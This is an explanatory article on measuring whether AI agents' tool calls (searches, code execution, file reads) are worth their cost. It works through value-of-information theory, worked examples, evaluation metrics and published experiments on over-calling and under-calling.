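# Measuring when an AI agent's tool calls are worth making

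## Tool calls, what they cost, and two ways to get them wrong

An AI agent is a large language model, a program that reads and produces text, connected to other software that it can operate. To look up a price, run a program or change a file, the model writes a request in a fixed format, called a tool call. Other software carries out the request and returns the result. Agents often make tool calls that add nothing, and they sometimes give a wrong answer without making a call that would have corrected it. Since 2023, researchers have been trying to measure both errors and train models to avoid them.

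### One run of an agent

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the loop assumed in most of this research. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one accepts. When a user's message arrives, the model either answers or writes a tool call. If it writes a call, the surrounding software (the harness) runs the operation and sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the call and the result. The model then either answers or calls another tool. The run normally ends when the model replies without a call.

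Anthropic's *Web search tool* includes a sample run about the birth date of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The model searches for "claude shannon birth date", gets a Wikipedia page among the results, and answers April 30, 1916, with a citation. The run uses one search, 6,039 input tokens and 931 output tokens, where a token is about four characters of text. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, as of October 2026, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those rates, plus one cent for the search, the answer costs a little over five cents.

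Anthropic's own guidance lists established facts among the things Claude answers directly, and Shannon's birth date very probably appears many times in a large model's training text. The search added a citation, which may be worth five cents, but only to a reader who wants to check the date.

Other tasks require a tool. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, contrast Tim Cook's association with Apple, which changes slowly if at all, with the identity of Apple's newest chip. A model can recall the first from training, but no model, however large, can recall a chip released after its training text ends. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, add limits other than missing facts. A model can add 12 and 7 but will fail at arithmetic on numbers in the trillions, and it can predict the output of a one-line program but may lose its place when it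 traces an algorithm through twenty iterations. Some requests also call for an action, such as sending an email, which a model can draft but cannot send without a tool.

### What a call costs

The fee is the easiest cost to see. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches. It charges five cents an hour for code execution beyond a free monthly allowance, and nothing extra for code that runs alongside its newer search tools. These are small sums, but an agent may make dozens of calls in a session, and other services cost more. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, note that paid outside services can make up most of the cost of running an agent.

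Calls also take time. Each one adds at least one round trip between the model and the harness, plus the tool's own running time. In *TomasuLLM* (2026), tool execution took 35% of the elapsed time on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and 40% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026), the share ranged from 13% to 48% across tasks and harnesses, and waiting times varied by several orders of magnitude because a minority of calls were very slow.

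A less obvious cost comes from the way the loop works. The harness sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, as *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) explains, so the model reads each result again on every later turn. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Efficient Agents*, write the cost of an agent as the price of its tokens plus separate terms for tools, memory and retries, but they also point out that the output of one step becomes an input cost of the next. Suppose an agent makes *n* calls, one per turn, and each returns *r* tokens. It reads *r* tokens after the first call, 2*r* after the second, and so on, for a total of

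*r* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2.

Anthropic puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens. Twenty such pages contain 50,000 tokens, but a model that fetches them one at a time reads 525,000 in total, because it rereads the earlier pages after each fetch. It reads the first page twenty times and the last page once, so a needless call adds more tokens the earlier it is made.

Providers reduce this cost by storing text the model has already processed and charging less when the model reads it again. On most Claude models a re-read costs a tenth of the normal input price, and on Opus 5.5 a twentieth. The total can still be large. A research paper in PDF form comes to about 125,000 tokens, which Opus 5.5 reads for 50 cents, or about 63 cents with the surcharge for storing it. Re-reading it then costs 2.5 cents per turn, or a dollar over forty turns. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of four coding agents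 repairing bugs that required changes in several places, stored text made up 96% of all input. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) identifies input as the main driver of cost in coding agents, and finds that their tasks use about 3,500 times as many tokens as a typical single-round reasoning problem.

Trimming what tools return can increase an agent's costs. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and reading it again. Skipping calls the agent doesn't need is a more reliable way to save money.

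Some tool results do harm because they mislead the agent. *NoteVQA* (2026) compares a large open model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, with and without search on 252 questions from online communities. The model answered some of them correctly without search but incorrectly with it. In failed runs, it often settled on a wrong guess early and used later searches to support it. The questions were hard for a search engine because the answers tended to be in niche Chinese forums. Only about two of 1,623 web searches found useful evidence. The agent searched about as much on questions where search hurt, averaging 7.11 searches, as on those where it helped, averaging 6.91.

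Finally, a call can change something outside the conversation, for example by sending a message, overwriting a file or updating a customer's record. The agent can't fix a mistaken deletion by ignoring it, as it can with a useless search result. The potential harm depends on the tool's permissions and how often the agent uses the tool.

### Over-calling and under-calling

An agent *over-calls* when it makes calls that don't improve the result enough to justify their cost, and *under-calls* when it skips calls that would have. The search and code examples below adapt contrasts from Qian, Sun and their colleagues.

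| Tool | Over-calling | Under-calling |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Searching for the capital of France | Naming a company's newest chip from memory |
| Code execution | Starting Python to add 12 and 7 | Multiplying numbers in the trillions without running code |
| File access | Reopening an unchanged file whose text is already in the conversation | Rewriting a call to a function without opening the file that defines it |

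Both errors occur in practice. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* reports that expensive coding runs use some of their extra tokens on repeated file views. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) describes under-calling by large models that answered from memory, or invented the information, on tasks most of which required them to go online.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) divides over-calling into redundant use and irrelevant use. In redundant use, the model calls a tool for something it could have done alone. In irrelevant use, it calls a tool that has no bearing on the question, as when a model whose only tool is a weather service calls it to solve an equation. A model can avoid irrelevant calls by reading the tool's description, but to avoid redundant ones it needs some estimate of its own ability.

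Many studies define unnecessary and missed tool calls without considering a call's delay or expense. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines over-search as retrieving what the model already knows, and under-search as failing to look up what it needs. These errors are easier to measure because researchers don't have to decide how much a second of delay matters. But the definition treats a quick check of something the model knows but is unsure about the same as a long, needless search, so a high rate of over-search doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of waste.

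One agent can make both errors. In the same study, Search-R1, a search agent built on a model with 7 billion parameters, could have answered without searching in 27.7% of its search steps. Of the steps in which it did not search, 34% contained an error. Some of those errors may have been reasoning mistakes that searching would not have fixed, so 34% is better read as an upper bound on how often it failed to search when it should have. Telling it to search less would have addressed only the unnecessary searches and might well have made the missed ones more common.

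### Why the final score hides both errors

Most tests of agents report how often the final answer is right. Over-calling can leave this score unchanged, since an agent that answers correctly after nine searches gets full marks even if it would have been correct without any. Under-calling can lower the score, but an agent that answers wrongly because it didn't search gets the same zero as one that searched and misread the page.

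Averaging makes this worse, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Wu, Lee and colleagues gave models 500 requests to describe entities that had come up in real chat logs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without a search tool. When it could decide for itself, it searched on 32% of the requests and scored 0.85 again. From the two averages one would conclude that search made no difference. But if one takes the better of the with-search and without-search outcomes for each request, the score rises to 0.94, with searches on 39% of requests. Search was evidently worth something on a fair number of them, and the model was not reliably picking those. (The 0.94 is a ceiling. GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, and taking the better of two varying answers lifts an average even where the search contributed nothing.)

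Mistral 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters, is a clearer example from the same experiment. When it could choose whether to search, it never did, and it scored 0.70. It scored 0.83 when forced to search every time. Anyone who saw only the 0.70 would probably have blamed the score on weak knowledge.

Two versions of an agent can also have the same score but get different questions right. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) compares versions of an agent that searches scientific papers and finds that their overall accuracy was identical, though they differed substantially in which questions they got right.

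Adding a count of calls to the score is of limited help. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that, on questions where several agents disagreed, the agents that were right had made 14 fewer searches on average. The paper suggests that agents search for a long time at least partly because they are failing, so the others would not necessarily have been right had they stopped sooner. Judging whether a particular call was worth making requires knowing or estimating what would have happened without it.

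### From how to call to whether to call

The earliest researchers had the opposite worry, that models would use tools too little. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model with 6.7 billion parameters propose calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools at many points in ordinary text. They ran the calls and kept only those whose results made the next words easier to predict, by a set margin, than making no call or making the call without seeing its result. Then they trained the model on the text with those calls inserted. They used this test of usefulness only to choose training examples. When they evaluated the trained model, they encouraged calls by having it start one whenever the opening marker was among its ten most likely next tokens. By October 2023, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *MetaTool Benchmark for Large Language Models*, were asking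 eight models whether a request needed a tool at all. Llama2-13b answered yes for 6% of the requests that needed one. The smaller Llama2-7b answered yes for 85% of them, but only 53% of all its yes answers were correct, barely better than if it had answered yes every time. In 2025, *SMART* named needless calling "tool overuse", and the studies of 2026 mostly ask what causes it and how to stop it.

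Many of the agents in those studies learned to search by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards the ones that scored higher. In the simplest version, which Search-R1 uses, a correct final answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so a correct answer gets the same score whether it took one search or six.

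Sorting thousands of calls into needed and needless by hand is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the record and returns a label or a grade. *HiPRAG* (2025) used such judges during training, and in a manual audit they were 98.3% accurate on over-search and 95.6% on under-search. Accuracy may not be as high in another set-up, and when one label is rare, a judge can miss most of the rare cases and still have high overall accuracy.

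A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes a request. To build their probe, Sun and colleagues made each model answer without tools and labelled the tasks it failed as ones that needed a tool. They then fitted a simple statistical model to the activations at the last token of the request, before the model had written anything. If such a probe predicts well, the activations contain information about whether a tool is needed, but this doesn't show that the information affects whether the model calls one.

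## What makes a call worth making: the theory

In 1966 Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, argued that information has value only to the extent that it improves decisions, and showed how to calculate the most a decision maker should pay for it. *ToolGate* (2026), a study of agents that work with images, applies this idea to tool calls. Under this rule, an agent should look for outside evidence only when the expected gain in its final performance exceeds the cost.

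### The value of information

An agent facing a decision has a set of possible actions, which may simply be the answers it could give, and a probability for each way the world might be. The value of acting now is the expected utility of the best action available. If the agent makes a call first, it sees some result, revises its probabilities and picks the best action in the light of them. Averaging over the results that might come back gives the value of the call:

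value of the call = Σ *P*(result) × (value of acting after that result) − (value of acting now).

The call is worth making if this number is larger than its price. If no possible result would change what the agent does, the two terms are equal, so the call has no value.

If an agent is 90% sure of an answer and can make a tool call, such as a search, that would settle it, the search raises its chance of being right from 0.9 to 1. The search is therefore worth a tenth of the value of a right answer. If a right answer is worth 20 cents and a search costs one cent, the search is worth two cents and the agent should make it. An agent that is 96% sure should answer without searching, because the search is then worth only 0.8 cents. The break-even point is 95%. It rises to 99.5% if a right answer is worth two dollars, so a fixed rule such as "search when less than 95% sure" is correct for only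 one ratio of the search's price to the answer's value.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the formula to decide when an agent should ask its user a question. At each turn, the agent estimates the value of several candidate questions and subtracts a fixed penalty for bothering the user. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if none has a positive net value. They tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on tasks that included a guessing game in which naming the right animal earned 1 point and naming the right medical condition earned 10. Across all tasks and penalties, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

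The language model had to supply the probabilities itself by writing out an estimate for each possibility and each reply. To keep the sum manageable, the method used only questions with a short list of possible answers. A web search can return almost anything, so its value is much harder to estimate this way.

Howard's theory also assumes that the decision maker uses new information correctly. Such a person never expects to do worse by looking at free information, because they can ignore it. A language model may fail to ignore a misleading page and abandon a correct answer after reading it. Any measure of how much a call helps a real agent therefore has to allow for negative values.

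### Need, utility and a limited number of calls

Wu and colleagues turn the theory into quantities that researchers can measure. They score a model's answer to each task twice, on a scale from 0 to 1, once without the tool and once when the model has to use it. The model *needs* the tool if its score without it falls below some threshold of acceptable quality. The *utility* of the call is the difference:

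utility = score with the tool − score without it.

If calls are free, the model should call whenever the utility is positive. If they have a price, it should call when the expected gain is larger than the price. If it may make at most *K* calls over a set of tasks, it should use them on the *K* tasks with the largest positive gains, or on every task with a positive gain if there are fewer than *K*.

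A price and a budget require different reasoning. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, distinguish the two for sensor readings and medical tests. A price is deducted from the reward for each reading or test, while a budget caps the total price and leaves the reward unchanged. An agent can consider each task separately under a price, but under a budget the worth of a call also depends on the other tasks. A gain of 0.2 is a good use of the last call if the next-best task would gain 0.1, but a poor one if another task would gain 0.5. An agent that handles tasks one at a time doesn't know how much later tasks would gain. When Wu and colleagues measure how well a model uses a budget, they keep the first *K* calls it makes, so a model that searches freely at the start uses up its budget on the earliest tasks.

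Need limits utility. No score can exceed 1, so a model that scores 0.9 alone can gain at most 0.1 from any tool, and a model that already scores 1 can only match that score or do worse. But a large need doesn't guarantee a large gain, because the search engine may not have the answer, or the model may misread a page that does. Need depends only on the model and the task. Utility is harder to predict because it also depends on the tool and on how the model uses what the tool returns.

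The threshold also affects whether a model needs to search under this definition. If 0.8 counts as acceptable, a model that scores 0.85 alone doesn't need to, though a good search might still raise its score by up to 0.15. Whether that gain justifies the search depends on the resources the search uses.

### A hundred questions

In a made-up example, an agent gets 100 questions, 60 easy and 40 hard. Working alone, it answers 95% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones correctly. With a search, it answers 75% of the hard ones correctly but only 92% of the easy ones, because the search occasionally turns up something misleading. The utility of a search is therefore 0.35 on a hard question and −0.03 on an easy one.

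If the agent never searches, it gets 57 easy and 16 hard questions right, 73 in all. If it always searches, it gets 55.2 and 30, or 85.2. Searching only on the hard questions gives 57 and 30, which is 87 right answers from 40 searches. The 60 searches on easy questions lose 1.8 answers, but a comparison of the averages with and without search would miss this because it would show only the overall gain of 12.2.

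Most of the benefit comes from searching on the right questions. An agent that spread 40 searches at random over the 100 questions would get about 77.9 right, only 4.9 more than with no searches. Using the same 40 searches on the hard questions adds 14 correct answers.

Real agents can't sort questions perfectly. Suppose this one searches on 80% of the hard questions and 20% of the easy ones, for 44 searches in total. It then gets 83.8 right, 1.4 fewer than if it had searched every time. Searching every time would be better if only right answers mattered. But choosing saves 56 searches, so it is better overall when avoiding a search is worth more than about 0.024 of a right answer. Calling every time is hard to beat when calls use few resources and rarely do harm.

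The figure of 87 is the best possible for an agent that knows only whether each question is hard or easy. Someone who had seen the agent answer every question with and without search could do better by picking the better answer each time. If success with search is independent of success without it, at least one of the two answers is right on 85% of the hard questions and 99.6% of the easy ones. Picking with hindsight then gives about 93.8 right answers from only 21 searches. The extra 6.8 right answers come from knowing how particular attempts turned out, which an agent cannot know before it makes them.

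A search can also look wasted in hindsight even though it had a positive expected gain when the agent made it. Suppose instead that searching never turns a right answer to a hard question into a wrong one. It then turns 14 of the 40 hard questions from wrong to right. The other 26 searches change nothing, because the agent would have been right anyway or is wrong with or without the search. Each of those 26 still had an expected gain of 0.35 when the agent made it, and the agent couldn't tell them from the 14 that helped.

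The 0.94 that Wu and colleagues obtained for GPT-5.5 is a hindsight figure of this kind. Calculating it takes two runs per task because, as *ToolGate* points out, a single run shows the outcome with the call or without it, but not both.

### Right answers per call

It is tempting to reduce accuracy and calls to one number. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, do so with *tool productivity*, which they define over a whole test set as

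tool productivity = number of questions answered correctly / total number of tool calls.

In the example, an agent that searches on all 40 hard questions gets 87 questions right and has a productivity of 87/40, or about 2.2. An agent that searches on only 10 of them gets 76.5 right and has a productivity of 7.65. The second agent's productivity is more than three times as high, even though it gets 10.5 fewer questions right.

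The problem is that the numerator includes the 73 questions that the agent would have answered correctly without searching. The fewer searches the agent makes, the larger each search's share of those 73. Productivity peaks at 73.35 with a single search and is undefined with none, because the formula then divides by zero. Tokens per correct answer, another ratio in use, varies less sharply because even an unaided answer takes some tokens, but it also counts answers that the agent would have gotten right without the tool.

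Published results show the same effect. One of the experiments by Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on a set of factual questions called Natural Questions. They compared an ordinary Search-R1 agent with one trained by the same algorithm to make fewer calls. Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 35.5%, searches per question fell from 1.74 to 1.01, and productivity rose by 51%. Dividing the lost accuracy by the saved searches shows that the trade is a good one only if a search costs more than about 0.066 of a right answer. The rise of 51% gives no hint of that. With a different training algorithm, their method raised accuracy to 44.4% while still making about one search per question, an improvement whatever a search costs. (They report accuracy and call counts next to productivity, so a reader can make these comparisons.)

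Productivity also becomes erratic when calls are rare. *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rely less on running code and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The trained model's accuracy was 92.8% with 0.02 calls per problem, against 91.0% with 0.83 calls for the ordinary version. Productivity, or accuracy divided by calls, therefore rises from about 110 to 4,640, but because 0.02 is rounded, the trained model's true ratio could be anywhere from roughly 3,700 to 6,200.

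Counting only the right answers that search adds would remove the 73 from the numerator, but the two policies would then tie. Ten searches on hard questions add 3.5 right answers and 40 add 14, so both policies gain 0.35 per search. The ratio measures the average value of a call, so an agent can score well while skipping most of the useful calls.

Subtraction avoids this. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, define the payoff of a set of tools as the value of the task outcome minus the total cost of the tools, multiplied by a price that converts cost into units of task value. Applied to the example with a price of 0.05 right answers per search, the same kind of score gives a sensible order:

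| Policy | Searches | Right answers | Right answers per search | Right answers minus 0.05 per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0 | 73 | undefined | 73 |
| Search on 10 hard questions | 10 | 76.5 | 7.65 | 76 |
| Search on all 40 hard questions | 40 | 87 | 2.18 | 85 |
| Always search | 100 | 85.2 | 0.85 | 80.2 |

Searching on all the hard questions is the best policy for any penalty per search below 0.35. Above that, the penalty exceeds the gain from searching even on a hard question, so the agent should never search.

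Someone still has to decide how much a call must improve the success rate to be worth making, and researchers often prefer not to. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) plots each agent as a point, with its success rate on one axis and its average number of calls on the other. The agent's score is the area of the rectangle between that point and the worst possible corner, which is no successes and 20 calls per task, the most allowed. The choice of cap implicitly sets how much a call must improve the success rate, so changing the cap can change the ranking. In the 100-question example, a cap of 20 ranks the policies correctly: the area is about 17.1 for searching on all the hard questions and 15.2 for searching on ten. With a cap of one search per question, the areas would be 0.52 and 0.69, and the order would be wrong again.

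### Calls that depend on each other

The example allows one search per question, but agents often make dozens of calls on a task, and the later ones build on the earlier ones. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, define the marginal utility of the *i*-th call in a run as

*P*(task solved, given calls 1 to *i*) − *P*(task solved, given calls 1 to *i* − 1).

If the chance of success starts at 0.3 and is 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 after each of three calls, the calls' marginal utilities are 0.2, 0 and 0.4, which add up to the total rise of 0.6. Iskandar and Gamez count a call as useful if its marginal utility is positive (an LLM judge decides the sign), and define *tool efficiency* as the share of calls that are useful. The efficiency of this run is two thirds. An agent that made one useful call and then gave up would have an efficiency of 1, so this ratio too can detect over-calling but not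 under-calling.

The definition doesn't specify what the agent does after the call. For example, an agent asked where the author of an obscure novel went to university has to search for the author's name and then for the author's education. If it had to answer immediately, its chance of being right might be 5% at the start, still 5% after the first search, and 90% after the second. If we take the definition to mean that the agent answers right after the call, the first search was useless, even though the agent needed the name to do the second.

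If the agent is allowed to carry on, its chance of eventual success is already high before it searches for the name, because it is about to make that search. The search therefore barely changes that chance, and its marginal utility is again close to zero. To measure the search's value, we have to compare the run with one in which the agent carries on but *cannot* look up the name.

An agent faces the same problem in advance when it decides whether to continue. Feng and colleagues study a system that receives a ranked list of tools and decides how far down the list to go before the agent starts work. In their main version, the task has value only if the agent gets every tool it requires. Suppose a task is worth 1 and requires two tools, and each tool taken subtracts 0.1 from the payoff. Taking neither gives a payoff of 0, taking one gives −0.1, and taking both gives 0.8. A rule that looks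 only one tool ahead would take neither. So they train their system to compare stopping now with the best stopping point further down the list. In a live test on customer-service tasks, it gave the agent an average of 4.4 lookup tools instead of 7, with a similar success rate. These numbers count the tools available to the agent, not the calls it made.

They also prove that ranking tools by usefulness alone can't produce the right choice when their costs differ. If a database query adds 0.5 to the value of a task and costs 0.6, while a file read adds 0.3 and costs 0.1, the agent should read the file and skip the query. A cut-off based on usefulness alone would include the query whenever it included the file read.

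The danger of looking only one step ahead was known from earlier work on how programs should ration computation. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) analyse a decision maker who can gather evidence before choosing an action, with a fixed penalty for each piece, as when a Go program simulates possible continuations before it moves. A one-step rule gathers another piece only if the expected benefit of that piece alone outweighs the penalty. This rule tends to stop too early because changing a decision often takes more than one piece of evidence. They prove that whenever the one-step rule would continue, the best policy would too. *Learning to select computations* (2017) corrects for the early stopping with a definition from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's 1991 work. The value of a computation is the expected improvement from performing it *and then continuing in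 the best possible way*, minus the total penalty for the whole sequence.

*On the Economic Value of Signals* (Bagh and Kusunose, 2019) gives conditions under which each additional unit of information is worth more than the last, whereas most goods are worth less per unit the more of them one has.

Hay and colleagues also prove that, under the best policy, the average number of pieces of evidence an agent gathers is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for gathering one piece. On a hard question in the example, perfect information would raise the chance of a right answer from 0.4 to 1, a gain of 0.6. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, the best policy makes at most 12 searches on average. On an easy question the gain is 0.05, so the limit is an average of one search. Need therefore limits the expected number of calls in a run as well as the utility of a single call.

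The limit applies only to the average. Hay and colleagues construct a case in which the evidence keeps balancing out, so the best policy occasionally continues arbitrarily long and spends more than the decision was ever worth. Continuing is still right, because the agent can't recover what it has already spent and the next piece of evidence is worth getting. One very long run is therefore weak evidence that an agent is wasting calls, much weaker than a high average over many similar tasks.

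Nobody can expect an agent to work all this out exactly. Krause and Guestrin prove that choosing the best *k* observations is intractable in general, even when the variables form a fairly simple network. The problem is complete for a class that computer scientists believe is significantly harder than NP. Choosing observations greedily, one at a time, is much easier but has no general guarantee of a good result. Both the agent and anyone evaluating it therefore have to estimate how much a call will help.

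### Calls that only confirm

Agents often look up something they already believe and find that they were right. Some of these checks are well worth making, because the agent doesn't know beforehand what they will show. Their measured utility is zero, however, because the answer stays the same. Ye and colleagues list the "re-verification of a confirmed result" among calls that return no new information relevant to the task.

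Suppose an agent is 90% sure the answer is A and otherwise thinks it is B. It can consult a source that picks the right one of the two 95% of the time. If the source agrees, the agent becomes 99.4% sure of A. If the source disagrees, B becomes the likelier answer, at 68%, and the agent should switch. Overall it will be right 95% of the time instead of 90%, so the check is worth 0.05 of a right answer. In the 86% of cases where the source agrees, the check will look pointless afterwards.

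If the source is right only 85% of the time, a disagreement would still leave the agent 61% sure of A, so it should stick with A whatever it reads. The check then has no value, even if it uses no resources. For any choice between two candidate answers, the value of a check is the source's reliability minus the agent's confidence, or zero if that difference is negative.

The value of a second check depends on the result of the first. If the 95% source agreed, one more check with an equally reliable and independent source has no value by itself, because a disagreement would only bring the agent back to 90% and would not change its answer. Planning two more checks has a little value, because two disagreements in a row would justify a switch, but this adds only about 0.003 of a right answer. If the first source disagreed, a second check is worth 0.27, more than five times as much as the first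 one was. On these numbers, an agent gains far more from following up a contradiction than from rechecking a result that a good source has already confirmed. Two web pages that copied the same text count as one source in this calculation.

When the stakes are higher, a check is worth making even if the agent is much more confident. Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder and is 98% sure that it contains only temporary files. Listing the contents first costs one cent, and deleting the wrong folder would cost 500 dollars. The listing is worth ten dollars on average, a thousand times its price, even though it will confirm the agent's belief 98 times out of 100. A score that counted only the calls that changed something would mark those 98 listings as unnecessary.

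The calculation is accurate only if the agent's confidence is accurate. If the agent is 98% sure in situations where it is right 90% of the time, it values the listing at 10 dollars when the listing is worth 50. At a cent per listing, this error doesn't change the decision. If the check cost 20 dollars, for instance because a person had to review the folder, the agent would wrongly skip it.

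## Running the same task with and without the tool

Researchers can measure the value of a tool call by running the same task without the tool, with the tool required, and with the model free to choose whether to use it. Comparing the first two runs gives the utility of the call, and the third shows whether the model makes the calls that help and skips the ones that don't. This way, researchers don't have to judge whether a call looked necessary.

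### Seven models, a search engine and a calculator

Wu and colleagues ran this comparison on six open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They tested two tools, search and a calculator, on three sets of tasks each. The search tool returned up to five results, each with a title, a snippet and a link. The search tasks were the 500 requests to describe an entity, 500 questions from real users, such as how Walmart's retirement plan works, and 314 short factual questions, such as where the singer Usher was born. The calculator tasks were 1,319 school word problems with the small numbers replaced by large ones, 1,000 chained multiplications, and 1,000 squares of numbers with 4 to 40 digits.

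Arithmetic is easy to mark, but for the entity descriptions and user questions, GPT-4o split each answer into claims and checked them against the web. The score was the share of claims it judged correct. Three people reviewed its verdicts on 100 answers, and their rates of agreement ranged from 92% to 99.9%. Wu and colleagues treat this as only a limited check, because two of the reviewers disagreed with almost none of the verdicts.

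The table gives the results on the entity task. The "random" column, calculated from the other figures, is the expected score if the model had searched equally often but on randomly chosen requests.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides (share searched) | Same number at random | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.66 | 0.81 |
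| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.85 | 0.94 |

GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B chose when to search noticeably better than chance. GPT-OSS-120B got almost three quarters of the benefit of always searching with 30% of the searches. Three other models searched on nearly every task, so they made almost no choices about when to search. GPT-5.5's searches gained it nothing on average, but always searching would have gained it only 0.01.

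Mistral's zero probably has something to do with the wording. The entity request asks what the model *knows* about something, which may sound like an instruction to answer from memory. The same model searched on 44% of the real users' questions and about 80% of the short factual ones. (An appendix table lists 172 searches for Mistral on the entity task with the same score of 0.70, so the zero itself is not certain.)

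Wu and colleagues also split GPT-OSS-120B's entity results by whether the request needed search. They count a request as needing search if the model's answer without it scores below 0.9, which was true of 350 of the 500 requests. Search moved 154 of those 350 (44%) into a higher score band. It moved 48 of the 150 requests that didn't need search (32%) into a lower one. One of these 48 requests was about "Sky Blue". Without search, the model described the colour and scored 1. The search returned pages about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and the model wrote about the club instead and scored 0.58.

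When Wu and colleagues repeated the task with Perplexity's search engine, GPT-OSS-120B searched on 79 of the 173 requests where search helped and on 65 of the other 327. It was one of the better models at deciding when to search, but it missed more than half of the useful searches.

Forced searching lowered the average score in two cases. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.53 to 0.45 on the real users' questions, and GPT-5.5 fell from 0.65 to 0.57 on the short factual ones. Because the short factual answers are either right or wrong, we can infer from GPT-5.5's hindsight optimum of 0.76 that search corrected about 11% of its answers and turned about 19% from right to wrong. Searching helped weaker models a lot on the same questions, raising Qwen3-30B-A3B from 0.20 to 0.62. The experiment may be somewhat unfair to GPT-5.5, because Wu and colleagues capped every answer at 512 tokens, which leaves a model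 little room to reason about what it found.

Forcing the six open models to use a calculator lowered all their scores on the word problems, even though a calculator doesn't return misleading pages. Llama3.2-3B's score fell from 0.18 to 0.02, as 10 wrong answers became right and 219 right answers became wrong. The calculator's arithmetic is exact, so the errors must come from what the model entered or how it used the result. On the chained multiplications, most models used the calculator far more than they needed to. GPT-5.5 was right 99% of the time without it but still called it on 66% of the problems. Those calls did no harm and the calculator was free, so they wasted only some tokens and a little time.

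### Spending a limited budget

Wu and colleagues also gave each model an imaginary $10,000 for a whole task and varied the price of a call, so that the money covered from 1% of the requests to all of them. The prompt gave the price, the total budget, and the number of requests answered and calls made so far. One version also gave the number of calls left.

When told how many calls they had left, most models made fewer calls as the price rose, but they still overspent. At $50 a call, the budget covers 200 of the 500 entity requests, and Gemma and Qwen3-30B-IT often exceeded the budget even at higher prices. Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed closest to the limit. When the models had to calculate the remaining calls themselves, which takes one subtraction and one division, none stayed within the budget.

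The models also chose poorly which requests to use search on. When allowed the fewest calls, some did find the single request where search helped most, but their choices matched the best ones far less closely as more calls became available. Most models even gained slightly more from search when the prompt didn't mention its price.

Only the first calls within the budget count, which hurts models that call the tool on almost every request. Limited to 100 searches, Gemma scored 0.63 on the entity task, about what it would have scored if the 100 requests had been chosen at random. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.68 with the same limit, compared with about 0.64 for random choice. Gemma's score rose to 0.66 when a classifier trained on its internal activations chose which requests to search for.

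### How much of the hindsight score is luck

The hindsight optimum takes the better of two runs on every request, so it can beat both averages even if the tool contributes nothing. Suppose a model has an 85% chance of answering any question correctly, with or without search. The chance that at least one of two independent runs is right is

1 − 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.9775.

Search has no effect in this example, but someone comparing 97.75% with 85% would conclude that better decisions about searching could remove most of the model's errors.

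GPT-5.5's result is open to this objection. Wu and colleagues ran the model at temperature 1, where its answers vary from run to run, because OpenAI doesn't offer temperature 0 for it. Its hindsight score of 0.94 is 0.09 above its score without search. In the example, luck alone could produce a gap of up to 0.1275, so we can't tell how much of the 0.09 comes from search. Wu and colleagues do describe the optimum as an upper bound that no usable policy could be expected to reach.

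The 97.75% figure assumes that the model has the same 85% chance of getting each question right. If it always got 85% of the questions right and always got the other 15% wrong, taking the better of two runs on each question would still give 85%. If it always got 70% right and had an even chance on each of the other 30%, its average would again be 85%, but the better of two runs would give 92.5%.

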